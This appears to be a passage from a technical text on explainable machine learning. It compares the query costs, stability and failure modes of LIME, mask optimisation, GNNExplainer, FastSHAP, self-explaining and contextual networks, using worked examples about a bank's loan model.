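The number of queries multiplies when each step of a search requires a new explanation, as in the stability test by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Each search evaluated LIME 40 times, with 100 samples each time by default, so it took about 4,000 queries. With 5,000 samples per explanation, it would have taken 200,000. But 100 samples give about seven times as much sampling noise as 5,000, so some of the instability they found in LIME may come from using so few samples.

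### Learning a mask for one image

Their complaint about a "full-fledged optimization subroutine" fits methods that solve a new optimisation problem for every input. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) look for the smallest part of an image that, when blurred, makes a classifier's score drop sharply. They fit no surrogate because the blurred region is the explanation.

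The unknowns are the entries of a mask m, a grid of 28 × 28 numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps a part of the image and 0 deletes it. The program minimises

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|³ + average of f(image blurred according to m)

The first term penalizes every part deleted, and the second penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring entries, which favours smooth regions. The third is the classifier's score for the original class, averaged over random shifts of up to three pixels. Fong and Vedaldi set λ₁ to 0.0001 and λ₂ to 0.01.

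One explanation then goes as follows:

1. The program starts from a circular mask in the centre of the image, the smallest that removes 99% of the score that blurring the whole image would remove.
2. It enlarges the mask eightfold to 224 × 224, smooths it, shifts it slightly at random and blurs the image where the mask is low.
3. A forward pass through the classifier gives the score, and the program adds the two penalties.
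4. A backward pass gives the gradient, which shows how the total would respond to a small change in each of the 784 entries.
5. Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, changes all the entries with a learning rate of 0.1.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done 300 iterations.

Fong and Vedaldi write that LIME takes much longer to converge than their method, comparing its 5,000 samples with their 300 iterations. This understates the computation their method needs, because each iteration includes a backward pass as well as a forward pass, and a backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation. Their 300 iterations are therefore equivalent to about 900 LIME queries. That is still far fewer than 5,000, but the iterations have to run one after another. On hardware that processes 100 images at once, LIME needs only 50 rounds and could finish sooner.

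They also call their method model-agnostic, though it needs gradients. A bank that rents its model, and so can only query it, would have to estimate each gradient by changing one entry at a time. That takes 785 queries per iteration and about 235,000 per explanation.

The method has to start from scratch on the next image. The finished mask shows where the evidence lies in this photograph, and in the next one the dog may be on the other side. The 300 gradients don't help either, because they describe the classifier's response to blurred versions of the first image. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) gives the same estimate of hundreds of forward and backward passes per explanation, and mentions training a second network to produce masks in a single pass.

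Optimisation also makes off-data inputs a bigger problem than sampling does, because an optimiser will move towards an unnatural image whenever that lowers the score, while a random sampler produces one only by accident. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's failed attempts, the mask left a pole standing and created sharp shapes in the sky that confused the classifier. They added the random shifts and the smoothness penalty to prevent this.

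*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two alternatives. Extremal Perturbations fixes the area of the mask in advance, so the result no longer depends on λ₁. RISE applies many random masks to the image and gives each part the classifier's average score over the masks that leave it visible. It needs no gradients, and the masked images can all be evaluated in parallel, so its computational demands are similar to LIME's.

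### What the starting point and step size decide

A least-squares fit with a unique solution gives the same coefficients wherever the calculation starts. Mask optimisation offers no such guarantee. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle only if it sees both wheels. Let a and b be the shares of the left and right wheel that the mask deletes, and let the program minimise

0.3(a + b) + (1 − a)(1 − b)

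The second term is the classifier's score. Deleting either wheel completely brings the total down to 0.3, the lowest possible, so there are two equally good explanations. Plain gradient descent, which moves a by the step size times (0.7 − b) and b by the step size times (0.7 − a), gives these results:

| Starting mask (a, b) | Step size | Mask after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | (1, 0): the left wheel |
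| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.1 | (0, 1): the right wheel |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | (0.7, 0.7): part of each, with a total of 0.51 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.001 | (0.66, 0.52): hardly moved |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 5 | (0, 0): nothing, though one more step would delete everything |

The third row is a poor solution, but the program stays there because the gradient is zero. A centred circle would probably start near this point if the bicycle were in the middle of the photograph. Small random shifts could then determine which wheel the explanation shows, so the result would depend on the random seed.

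Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested real classifiers on 1,735 photographs, changing one setting of Fong and Vedaldi's method at a time. They compared maps made with the default 300 iterations to maps made with 10, 150 and 450, and maps made with the default blur radius of 10 to maps made with 5 and 30. For an ordinary network, the maps were highly sensitive to both settings. They also list the random seed as a setting that matters. Average accuracy over the whole dataset didn't reveal this sensitivity, so a published average doesn't show whether an individual explanation would hold under a different setting.

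The maps were much more stable for a network trained to resist small changes in its input, but that network classified only 56% of the standard test images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. A bank would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy to get more stable explanations.

### The same procedure on a graph

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. For the bank's fraud model, the explanation would be a small set of money transfers that is enough to make the model flag an account.

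The program gives every link in the account's surroundings an adjustable number M, which the function σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^(−M)) turns into a strength between 0 and 1. It then minimises

−log P(flagged | links weakened according to σ(M)) + penalties

The penalties favour a small number of links and strengths close to 0 or 1. After 100 to 300 passes, the program discards the weak links and returns the rest. The computation is small because the local graphs in the experiments had fewer than 100 nodes. But the strengths apply only to this account's links, so explaining another account requires a separate optimisation.

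Ying and colleagues admit that the objective isn't convex, meaning that it can have several minima. They report that the program usually finds a good one, but it can find a different one each time. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) compared the six most important links over five runs. The average distance between runs was 4.39 on an artificial dataset and 4.78 on molecules. If this distance counts the links that appear in only one of the two sets, more than two of the six links changed on average. An extra term proposed in the paper reduced the distances to 2.13 and 3.85. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) report in *GNNX-BENCH* that explainers started from different seeds give dissimilar explanations of the same model, which they also attribute to non-convexity.

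The step size may be part of the problem. Ying and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.001. Adam usually moves a number by at most about the learning rate in each pass, so 300 passes would change M by about 0.3. A link that starts with a strength of 0.5 could then only end up between roughly 0.43 and 0.57, and the random starting values would strongly influence the ranking. Fong and Vedaldi's rate of 0.1 is large enough for a mask entry to cross its whole range many times. An analyst who uses GNNExplainer should check the rate in her copy of the software and whether doubling the number of passes still changes the ranking.

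### When exact answers are hard

All these methods approximate. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision exactly, when the model is open to inspection and all its features are yes-or-no. "Polynomial" in the table means that the time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The other entries mean that no polynomial-time method exists, under assumptions that almost all researchers in the field accept.

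| Question | Decision tree | Linear model with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If these features stay fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

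NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are already hard, and researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder and #P-complete ones harder still.

Simple methods solve the easy cases. For the first question about a tree, the analyst counts the conditions the applicant doesn't meet on the path to each leaf with the opposite decision, and the lowest count is the answer. For the third question about a linear model, she holds features fixed one at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the refusal, until changing the rest could no longer reverse it.

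Neither linear models nor trees are simpler for every question. The table doesn't include the bank's forest, and the good results for a single tree don't carry over to it. A change that moves the applicant to a different leaf in one tree also moves her to different leaves in others, so the analyst can't go through the leaves one tree at a time.

Bassan and colleagues found that whether a whole model is harder to explain than one decision depends on the type of model. For linear models, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision takes polynomial time for one applicant but is coNP-complete for all applicants at once. For trees, it takes polynomial time for all applicants but is NP-complete for one. The single decision is also the harder case for neural networks. A single decision can be harder partly because the smallest set for all applicants is unique, so a program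 looking for it doesn't have to choose among many competing sets.

An analyst may be satisfied with a minimal reason, one from which no feature can be dropped, even if a shorter reason exists. A minimal reason can be much easier to find than the shortest one. Trying to drop each feature in turn takes only d checks, and each check is easy for a tree. Suppose a tree refuses anyone with missed payments, and also anyone who combines high debt, a short time in the job and a recent move. For an applicant with all four, the program could return the last three, although the missed payments alone would be enough.

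Hardness results also describe the worst models of a given size, and the bank's model may be far from the worst. The number of features matters too. With twenty yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible applications, so at a millisecond per query the analyst could try every one in about 17 minutes and answer all four questions exactly. With forty features, trying every application at the same rate would take about 35 years.

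Approximation can avoid the problem even for large models. The fourth question is #P-complete for neural networks, but the analyst can estimate the share of inputs with a "yes" from a random sample. By a standard bound, about 4,600 queries give the share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, for any model and any number of features. A surrogate benefits in the same way, because least squares takes the same amount of computation for any f.

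Sampling can't provide a guarantee. If one combination in a million would reverse the refusal, 5,000 random samples will miss it more than 99% of the time. The analyst can say only that her rule held in every sample. For a linear surrogate with yes-or-no features, she could answer all but the last question exactly by comparing the surrogate's output with the cut-off, but the guarantee would then cover the surrogate, not the model that produced the refusal.

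### Explaining a language model's answer

With language models, the computation needed for each query matters again. Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's file, which is 200 sentences long, and the model recommends a refusal. The analyst wants to know which sentences led to it. She can delete random sentences, record the probability that the model assigns to the word "refuse", and fit a linear surrogate with one coefficient per sentence.

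At 25 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads) per sentence, the file has 5,000 tokens. If each sample keeps half the sentences, 5,000 samples require 12.5 million tokens to explain one recommendation. Servers can often reuse their work on the opening that two prompts share, but this hardly helps because random deletion usually removes one of the first few sentences.

Fewer samples may be enough. Least squares needs at least 201 to determine 200 coefficients and a constant, but if only K of the d sentences matter, the Lasso can often find them with a number of samples that grows like K · log d. For ten sentences out of 200, that is about 50 times some constant, so a few hundred queries might be enough. If the recommendation depends on many sentences that each matter a little, the Lasso will still return a short list, so the analyst should keep some deletions out of the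 fit and check how well the surrogate predicts them.

Some providers return text but no probabilities. The analyst can estimate a probability by generating the recommendation repeatedly for each shortened file, since the answers may differ between runs, but an estimate to within 0.1 takes about 100 runs. She usually gets more for the same money by spreading the runs over different deletions and letting the regression average out the noise.

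Deleting one sentence at a time takes the fewest queries, 200 plus one for the full file, but it fails when the file repeats information. Suppose two sentences mention a bankruptcy, and the model recommends refusal if either is present. Deleting only one doesn't change the recommendation, so both get a score of zero. Repeatedly deleting a random half of the sentences gives each of the two a coefficient of 0.5, because the model always recommends refusal when that sentence is present and does so half the time when it's absent. But a file with half its sentences missing is very different from the one the bank submitted, and the model may respond to the gaps.

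A surrogate with a term for every pair of sentences could represent the repetition directly, but it would have 20,101 coefficients. The analyst would have to assume that nearly all of them are zero.

She can also work in two stages, first deleting whole sections and then deleting single sentences only within the sections that mattered. If the file has ten sections of twenty sentences, the first surrogate has 11 coefficients and each later one has 21, so about a hundred queries may be enough for each. If the two sentences about the bankruptcy are in different sections, deleting sections in random combinations will reveal both. In the second stage, she has to leave one of these sections out while she examines the other, or the repetition will hide both sentences again.

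## Avoiding a separate fit for every example

A surrogate fitted for one applicant cannot be reused for the next, even if their applications are nearly identical. The bank can avoid fitting a new surrogate each time by training a network that takes an application and outputs its explanation directly. Such a network is called an amortised explainer, because the computation used to train it is spread over many explanations. The bank could also replace its scoring model with one that produces coefficients as part of every prediction, but only if it is free to change the model. An amortised explainer also works for a model that the bank rents and cannot change.

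### Training an explainer once

For each applicant x, LIME looks for the coefficients β that minimise Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − β·z′)². The analyst could instead train a network e to minimise the same sum over many applicants at once:

Σₓ Σ_z πₓ(z) · (f(z) − e(x)·z′)²

The loss has a separate inner sum for each applicant, so a network flexible enough to give every applicant different coefficients minimises it by outputting those that a separate fit would have found. Training doesn't require any precomputed explanations. However, the loss includes the kernel and the sampling distribution, so the analyst still has to choose a neighbourhood and retrain the network to try another width ν.

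An early example comes from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Fong and Vedaldi's method optimises a separate mask for every image. Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to output the mask, using the loss

10 · roughness + 0.001 · area − log f(part kept) + 5 · f(part removed)^0.3

where f is the classifier's probability for the chosen class. The mask should be smooth and small, and the classifier should recognise the object from the part the mask keeps but not from the rest. After training on 250,000 images, the network could process more than 100 images a second. Optimising a single mask normally takes more than 100 iterations. Leaving aside the masking network's own computation, one pass over the training images therefore costs about as much as explaining 2,500 images separately.

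With ordinary training, the network masked the most prominent object whatever class it was given. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by giving it a wrong class 30% of the time and penalising any mask it then produced. Tests using only photographs of single objects would probably not have revealed the fault.

Dabkowski and Gal's main test has a similar weakness. They drew a box around each mask and checked whether it matched the object's position. The best version of their method failed on 36.7% of images, against 34.3% for a network trained on the objects' positions, which is impressive for a method that never saw those positions. But they point out that a classifier could recognise polar bears by the snow around them. A mask that correctly showed the snow would fail this test.

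### FastSHAP

The masking network needs the classifier's gradients during training. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer that needs only the model's outputs. It estimates Shapley values, which are also the solution of a weighted regression. Let s be a string of ones and zeros that marks the revealed features, and let v(s) be the expected output when only those are known. The Shapley values φ minimise the average of

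(v(s) − v(none) − s·φ)²

subject to the condition that they add up to v(all) − v(none). The average is over random subsets, and a subset that reveals k of the d features has a probability proportional to

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With twenty features, this makes the program about five times as likely to reveal one feature as to reveal ten. KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method, solves this regression separately for each input. FastSHAP trains a network on it:

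1. The program draws a past applicant and a random subset of her features.
2. The network reads her whole application and outputs an attribution for each feature.
3. The program adds the same amount to every attribution so that they have the correct total.
4. It adds up the attributions of the revealed features and compares the sum with v(s) − v(none).
5. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference, then starts again with another applicant.

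Suppose that v(none) is 0.10 and v(all) is 0.25. If revealing only income and missed payments gives an output of 0.20, their attributions should add up to about 0.10. All twenty attributions should add up to 0.15. If they add up to only 0.13, the program adds 0.001 to each to make up the missing 0.02. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction, made in step 3, never moves the attributions further from the true values. On census data, applying it throughout training cut the average distance from the true values from 0.050 to 0.023.

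The program also needs a value for v(s), and most models can't score an application with missing entries. By default, Jethani and colleagues train another network to predict f's output from the revealed features alone. Training this stand-in takes only one query to f for each training applicant. With 30,000 past applications, the bank would query f 30,000 times and use the stand-in for the rest of the training.

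That takes very little computation, but the stand-in only learns to predict f's outputs for real applicants. The explainer therefore estimates conditional Shapley values, which can give weight to a credit limit that f does not use. FastSHAP can use the marginal version of v(s) instead, but training then requires running f itself on artificial applicants.

Jethani and colleagues compared the accuracy of several methods on tabular data about news articles, census respondents and company bankruptcies. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP, which takes a single pass through its network. The best competing method, which averages over random feature orders and pairs each order with its reverse, needed 200 to 500.

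For images, nobody can compute the exact values, so Jethani and colleagues tested whether the patches ranked as important affected the classification. They removed patches in order of importance and recorded how often the class stayed the same, averaged over all stages of removal (lower is better). They also started from nothing and added the patches in the same order (higher is better). The results for a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10 were:

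| Method | Removing patches | Adding patches | Minutes per 1,000 images | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 694 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden patches set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 454 | none |
| KernelSHAP with the stand-in | 0.54 | 0.86 | 460 | 362 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.38 | none |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 538 |

GradCAM makes a heat map from the classifier's gradients. Like FastSHAP, CXPlain is an amortised explainer, though it doesn't estimate Shapley values. It is as fast as FastSHAP but did worse on both tests, so an amortised explainer's speed doesn't indicate its quality.

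FastSHAP and the version of KernelSHAP with the stand-in are meant to estimate the same values, but their scores differ, so at least one must be inaccurate. KernelSHAP's maps look noisy, and FastSHAP's network can smooth out such noise by learning from similar images. This explains why FastSHAP scored better when patches were removed, but not why KernelSHAP scored clearly better when they were added.

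### When the training pays for itself

If training takes T queries, a separate explanation takes q and the explainer takes a, training pays for itself after

N = T / (q − a)

explanations. For example, with T = 2,000,000, q = 5,000 and a = 0, this is 400 explanations. A bank that refuses 50 people a day would reach it in eight working days, but a bank that wants to examine thirty disputed refusals would spend over thirteen times as much as it would on separate fits.

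T could easily be higher. Jethani and colleagues used at least 32 subsets per applicant for their tables, and stopped training only after ten passes over the data without improvement. If the bank did the same for 30,000 applicants, with a new query to f for every subset, training would take at least 10 million queries, and the explainer would save queries overall only after about 2,100 explanations. Using a stand-in for f would avoid most of the training queries. But it would also reduce the queries needed for separate explanations, so the analyst shouldn't attribute the whole reduction to the explainer.

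q should be the number of queries a separate explanation needs to match the explainer's accuracy, which may be far fewer than 5,000. If q is 200 to 500, the number of evaluations for FastSHAP's best competitor, an explainer that takes 2,000,000 queries to train would save queries overall only after 4,000 to 10,000 explanations.

How soon FastSHAP saves computing time depends heavily on the method it is compared with. On CIFAR-10, its total time, including training, falls below KernelSHAP's after about 1,530 images, but below GradCAM's only after about two million. On Imagenette, a smaller set of larger photographs, FastSHAP breaks even with KernelSHAP after about 135 images. GradCAM's scores on Imagenette are close to FastSHAP's when patches are removed (0.52 against 0.51) but lower when patches are added (0.74 against 0.79).

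The bank also has to reach N before it next updates its model, because each update requires training the explainer again. The old explainer would still describe the previous model, and its output would not show that the model had changed.

Some models allow an alternative that takes less computation than training an explainer. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) mentions methods that use the internal structure of trees or neural networks, and notes that the values for a linear model follow directly from its coefficients. A bank that owns a tree-based model should try a method designed for trees before training an explainer, but this isn't an option if the bank rents its model and can't access the internal structure.

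### Applicants unlike the training data

In theory, FastSHAP's network outputs exact Shapley values for inputs from its training distribution, if it has enough training data, is sufficiently flexible and is perfectly optimised. This guarantee does not cover inputs from outside that distribution.

Explanations may also be inaccurate for rare kinds of applicants in the training data. If 20 of the 30,000 past applicants were company directors, errors ten times as large for them as for everyone else would raise the average squared error by only about 7%. The analyst could easily overlook that increase, and the program that decides when to stop training might not detect it. Repeating the explanation wouldn't reveal the errors, because the network gives the same output every time. The analyst can train a second network from a different random start and look for applicants whose explanations differ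 between the two, but that doubles the computation needed for training, and both networks may have the same errors.

The analyst can refine the network's output with a few queries about this applicant, but whether this helps depends on the method. Suppose the explainer outputs coefficients b, and she fits a linear surrogate by least squares to the residual, f(z) − b·z′. Subtracting b·z′ lowers the fitted coefficients by exactly b. When she adds b back, she gets the same coefficients, with the same noise, as if she had fitted f(z) directly, so the explainer's output doesn't improve the estimate.

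The starting point does affect the answer if she adds a penalty for moving away from it:

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − β·z′)² + α‖β − b‖²

This is ridge regression that pulls the coefficients towards b instead of zero, so b acts like the prior values in BayLIME. It helps if the explainer is roughly accurate and the queries are noisy, but for an unfamiliar applicant it pulls a reasonable estimate towards a bad guess.

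It seems safer to use the new queries as a test. The analyst can compare the explainer's predictions for 200 new samples with the model's outputs, and make a separate fit if the errors are much larger than usual. If 5% of applicants fail the test and need 5,000 more queries each, the average explanation takes 450 queries. Training would then start to save queries after about 440 explanations instead of 400, a small delay that is worth accepting to catch the worst errors.

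Methods that optimise a mask step by step benefit more directly, since they need fewer steps when they start from a mask close to the answer. But where several masks are equally good, as in the bicycle example, the explainer's output will determine which one the program returns.

### Models that output their own coefficients

In their 2018 paper on self-explaining neural networks, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed building the explanation into the model:

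f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + ... + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here h(x) lists the concepts present in the input, and θ(x) lists the coefficients a neural network produces for that input. For a table, h(x) can be the columns. The applicant's score is then the sum of her column values, each multiplied by her own coefficient for that column, so the bank has its explanation as soon as it has the score.

This form alone guarantees very little, because θ can be any function. Take a single feature and the model f(x) = x². The network could compute it by setting θ(x) = x. At x = 2 it would report a coefficient of 2, although the output rises at a rate of 4. The slope is

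f′(x) = θ(x) + x · θ′(x)

and the coefficient leaves out the second term, which comes from the coefficient itself changing with x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

J(x) contains the slopes of the concepts. When the concepts are the columns, the penalty is λ times the distance between the model's slopes and its reported coefficients. The penalty would be 2λ for the network above at x = 2.

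The penalty reduces accuracy, though only slightly in the paper's tests. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the largest λ tested, so errors rose by nearly half. On the Compas data, the self-explaining network outperformed logistic regression, with 82.02% accuracy against 78.54%, but a comparison with an ordinary neural network would better show how much the explanations reduce accuracy.

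The bank would still have to choose a neighbourhood. The penalty compares slopes at a single point, so it doesn't show how far from that point the coefficients hold. An applicant given a coefficient for income can't tell whether it applies to a raise of £100 or £10,000. The stability condition doesn't determine this range either, because its distance δ can differ for every input and be arbitrarily small.

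### Several sets of coefficients for one prediction

If h(x) = (1, 1) and the output is 2, the coefficients could be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (3, −1), since any pair that adds up to 2 gives the same prediction. The gradient penalty can distinguish between them once the function f is specified. If the network computes 2x₁ for every input, its slopes are (2, 0), and coefficients of (0, 2) would incur a penalty of about 2.8λ.

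But training settles the function as well. Suppose again that income and credit limit are equal for every past applicant, and let the network report the coefficients

θ(x) = (1 + c(x), 1 − c(x))

where c is any smooth function. The output is then x₁ + x₂ + c(x) · (x₁ − x₂). The last term is zero for every real applicant, so all choices of c give the same predictions. The slopes for these applicants are 1 + c(x) and 1 − c(x), which are exactly the reported coefficients, so the gradient penalty is zero too. One network could report (2, 0) for everybody, and another could report (2, 0) for one applicant and (−1, 3) for a richer one. The data and the gradient penalty can't distinguish them, so the result depends on the network's starting weights and on any other penalties.

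When the penalty is close to zero, the bank gains coefficients that correctly describe the slopes of the model that made the decision, which a surrogate fitted afterwards may not do. But the coefficients don't show that the data support this division between income and credit limit over any other, and retraining the model could change the division.

Learned concepts add another ambiguity. Suppose a model's output is income minus debt. If its concepts are income and debt, the coefficients are 1 and −1. If the network instead learns "income plus debt" and "income minus debt", the coefficients are 0 and 1. Both versions make the same predictions and have the same gradient penalty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add loss terms that favour sparse concepts from which the network can reconstruct the input, and they show users typical examples of each concept. These choices may make the concepts more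 readable, but the predictions don't determine which concepts to use.

More recent work has tried many other constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns that a separate structure for contributions doesn't guarantee meaningful ones, because the intermediate values may reflect spurious correlations or interactions between features. Some of the networks it lists limit the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, others keep a fixed number of features, and others build in the rules that define Shapley values. Each constraint makes the explanation tidier by assuming something about its form. Limiting the sum of absolute values can leave many pairs of coefficients equally good, as the Lasso does, while a network that can keep only one feature would have to drop income or credit limit.

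### Coefficients chosen by context

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) separates the information used to choose the coefficients from the features they apply to. In one experiment, a network predicted whether households in Uganda were poor. It used satellite images of the area to choose a linear formula, then applied the formula to 65 answers from a household survey. Each formula could combine as many as sixteen learned ones, but the network nearly always chose one of two, one mainly for urban areas and the other for rural ones.

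This is appealing because a person can read both formulas and see when the network uses each. The model was right for 81.5% of the test cases, against 77.4% for an ordinary network given the same images and answers, but that is a difference of only about six cases out of 142. On CIFAR-10, the error was 9.2% for the contextual network and 9.4% for an ordinary one. Requiring an explanation didn't reduce accuracy in either experiment, though neither shows a clear improvement.

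Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe a serious way these networks can fail. If the context is enough to predict the answer, the network can produce a formula that gives that answer whatever the features are. The explanation can then be meaningless even when the prediction is accurate. For example, the bank's network might use the whole application to predict a refusal, then output a formula that refuses nearly everyone. The formula would contain a coefficient for missed payments, but the applicant's payment record would not have affected the decision through that coefficient.

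Their remedy is to penalise the network if someone could guess the answer from its choice of formula alone. They measure this by the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the formula is known. In the Uganda experiment, they report an entropy of about 77% for one formula and 72% for the other, presumably as a share of the maximum, so the answer still depended heavily on the survey responses.

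They also prove a lower bound on how much the features contribute to accuracy:

contribution ≥ (δ − 1) / log₂K − ε

where K is the number of possible answers, δ is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and ε is the error rate. But with two possible answers, δ can't exceed 1, so the right-hand side is never above zero. For a decision to approve or refuse a loan, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing. The bank can check this more directly by keeping each applicant's formula, swapping in the features of other applicants, and counting how often the decision changes.

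### Training the model to agree with its surrogates

Lee and colleagues leave the form of the model unrestricted and instead train it so that simple surrogates can imitate it. They describe this as a cooperative game between a predictor f and a local surrogate g. For each training input x with correct answer y, the program fits the best surrogate to f's outputs in the neighbourhood of x. It then updates f to reduce

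error(f(x), y) + λ · difference(f(x), g(x))

and repeats the two steps. If both terms are squared differences and f is completely flexible, the best output for a fixed surrogate is

f(x) = (y + λ · g(x)) / (1 + λ)

so at λ = 1 the model's output on a training input lies halfway between the correct answer and the surrogate's prediction. This changes the model's decisions, not just their explanations. Some applicants might be refused by the retrained model who would have been approved without the penalty.

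On stock prices, training against the surrogates reduced the deviation from 0.571 to 0.427 and raised the forecast error only from 1.472 to 1.478 (all in hundredths). On bearing vibrations, the trade-off was harder to avoid:

| λ | Forecast error | Deviation from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 8.136 | 4.197 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 |
| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 |
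| One linear model throughout | 9.832 | 0 |

These numbers are also in hundredths. At λ = 0.1, the forecasts improve slightly but the surrogates fit hardly any better. At λ = 10, the deviation falls by 73%, but the model loses about two thirds of its advantage over a single linear model, so it becomes easier to explain largely because it becomes simpler.

Lee and colleagues also applied the game to a stock-price model that outputs its own coefficients. The coefficients changed by an average of 0.92 from one day to the next without the penalty, and by 0.74 with it. Having the model output its own coefficients didn't make them locally stable, and the penalty helped only a little.

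In their later paper on molecules, Lee and colleagues report better results. A network trained to agree with small decision trees predicted toxicity slightly better than an ordinary one, with an AUC of 0.826 against 0.815. Agreement with the trees rose from 0.922 to 0.967 at the molecules being explained, but only from 0.735 to 0.759 across their neighbourhoods. When Lee and colleagues required close agreement everywhere instead of penalising disagreement, neighbourhood agreement rose by only another 0.005, to 0.764, and the AUC for toxicity fell sharply, to 0.744.

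This method produces a model for which a local surrogate is more likely to be accurate, but the program still has to fit a separate surrogate to explain each new input. The method also depends on the neighbourhood in both training and explanation. A model trained to look linear over small changes in income could still behave erratically over larger ones.

### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

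Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations from self-explaining networks stay the same when the input changes slightly. They trained one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's networks to recognise handwritten digits using twelve concepts. They then searched for changes to an image that would keep the predicted digit the same but make the image's concepts resemble those of another digit. In their example, the network still classified a 9 correctly, but its concepts looked like those of a 2.

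The attack changed the concepts h(x), which the gradient penalty doesn't keep stable, and hardly changed the coefficients θ(x). With coefficients of (1, 1), for example, the concepts can change from (2, 0) to (0, 2) while the output stays at 2. Across the test set, the concepts of an altered image were typically closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of ordinary images of the same digit were to each other.

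The usual stability measure can't detect this. It divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so an attack that greatly changes the concepts makes the network look more stable. Zheng and colleagues show the extreme case with the prototype network of Li and colleagues, which compares images with learned examples. Its coefficients are fixed, so its score is always zero, the most stable possible. Yet after an attack on an image of a 2, the network still classified the image correctly but gave a 0 as the most similar example.

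These were deliberate attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost a third of the way from black to white if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The results show that someone could manipulate the explanations, but not how often ordinary variation would have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the networks on such attacks or requiring the concepts to be stable as well.

For a loan application, the bank can avoid this attack by using the columns as concepts, since nobody can then change the concepts without changing the application. If it uses learned concepts for the applicant's comments or scanned documents, it should test whether the concepts stay the same when someone rewords a comment or rescans a page.
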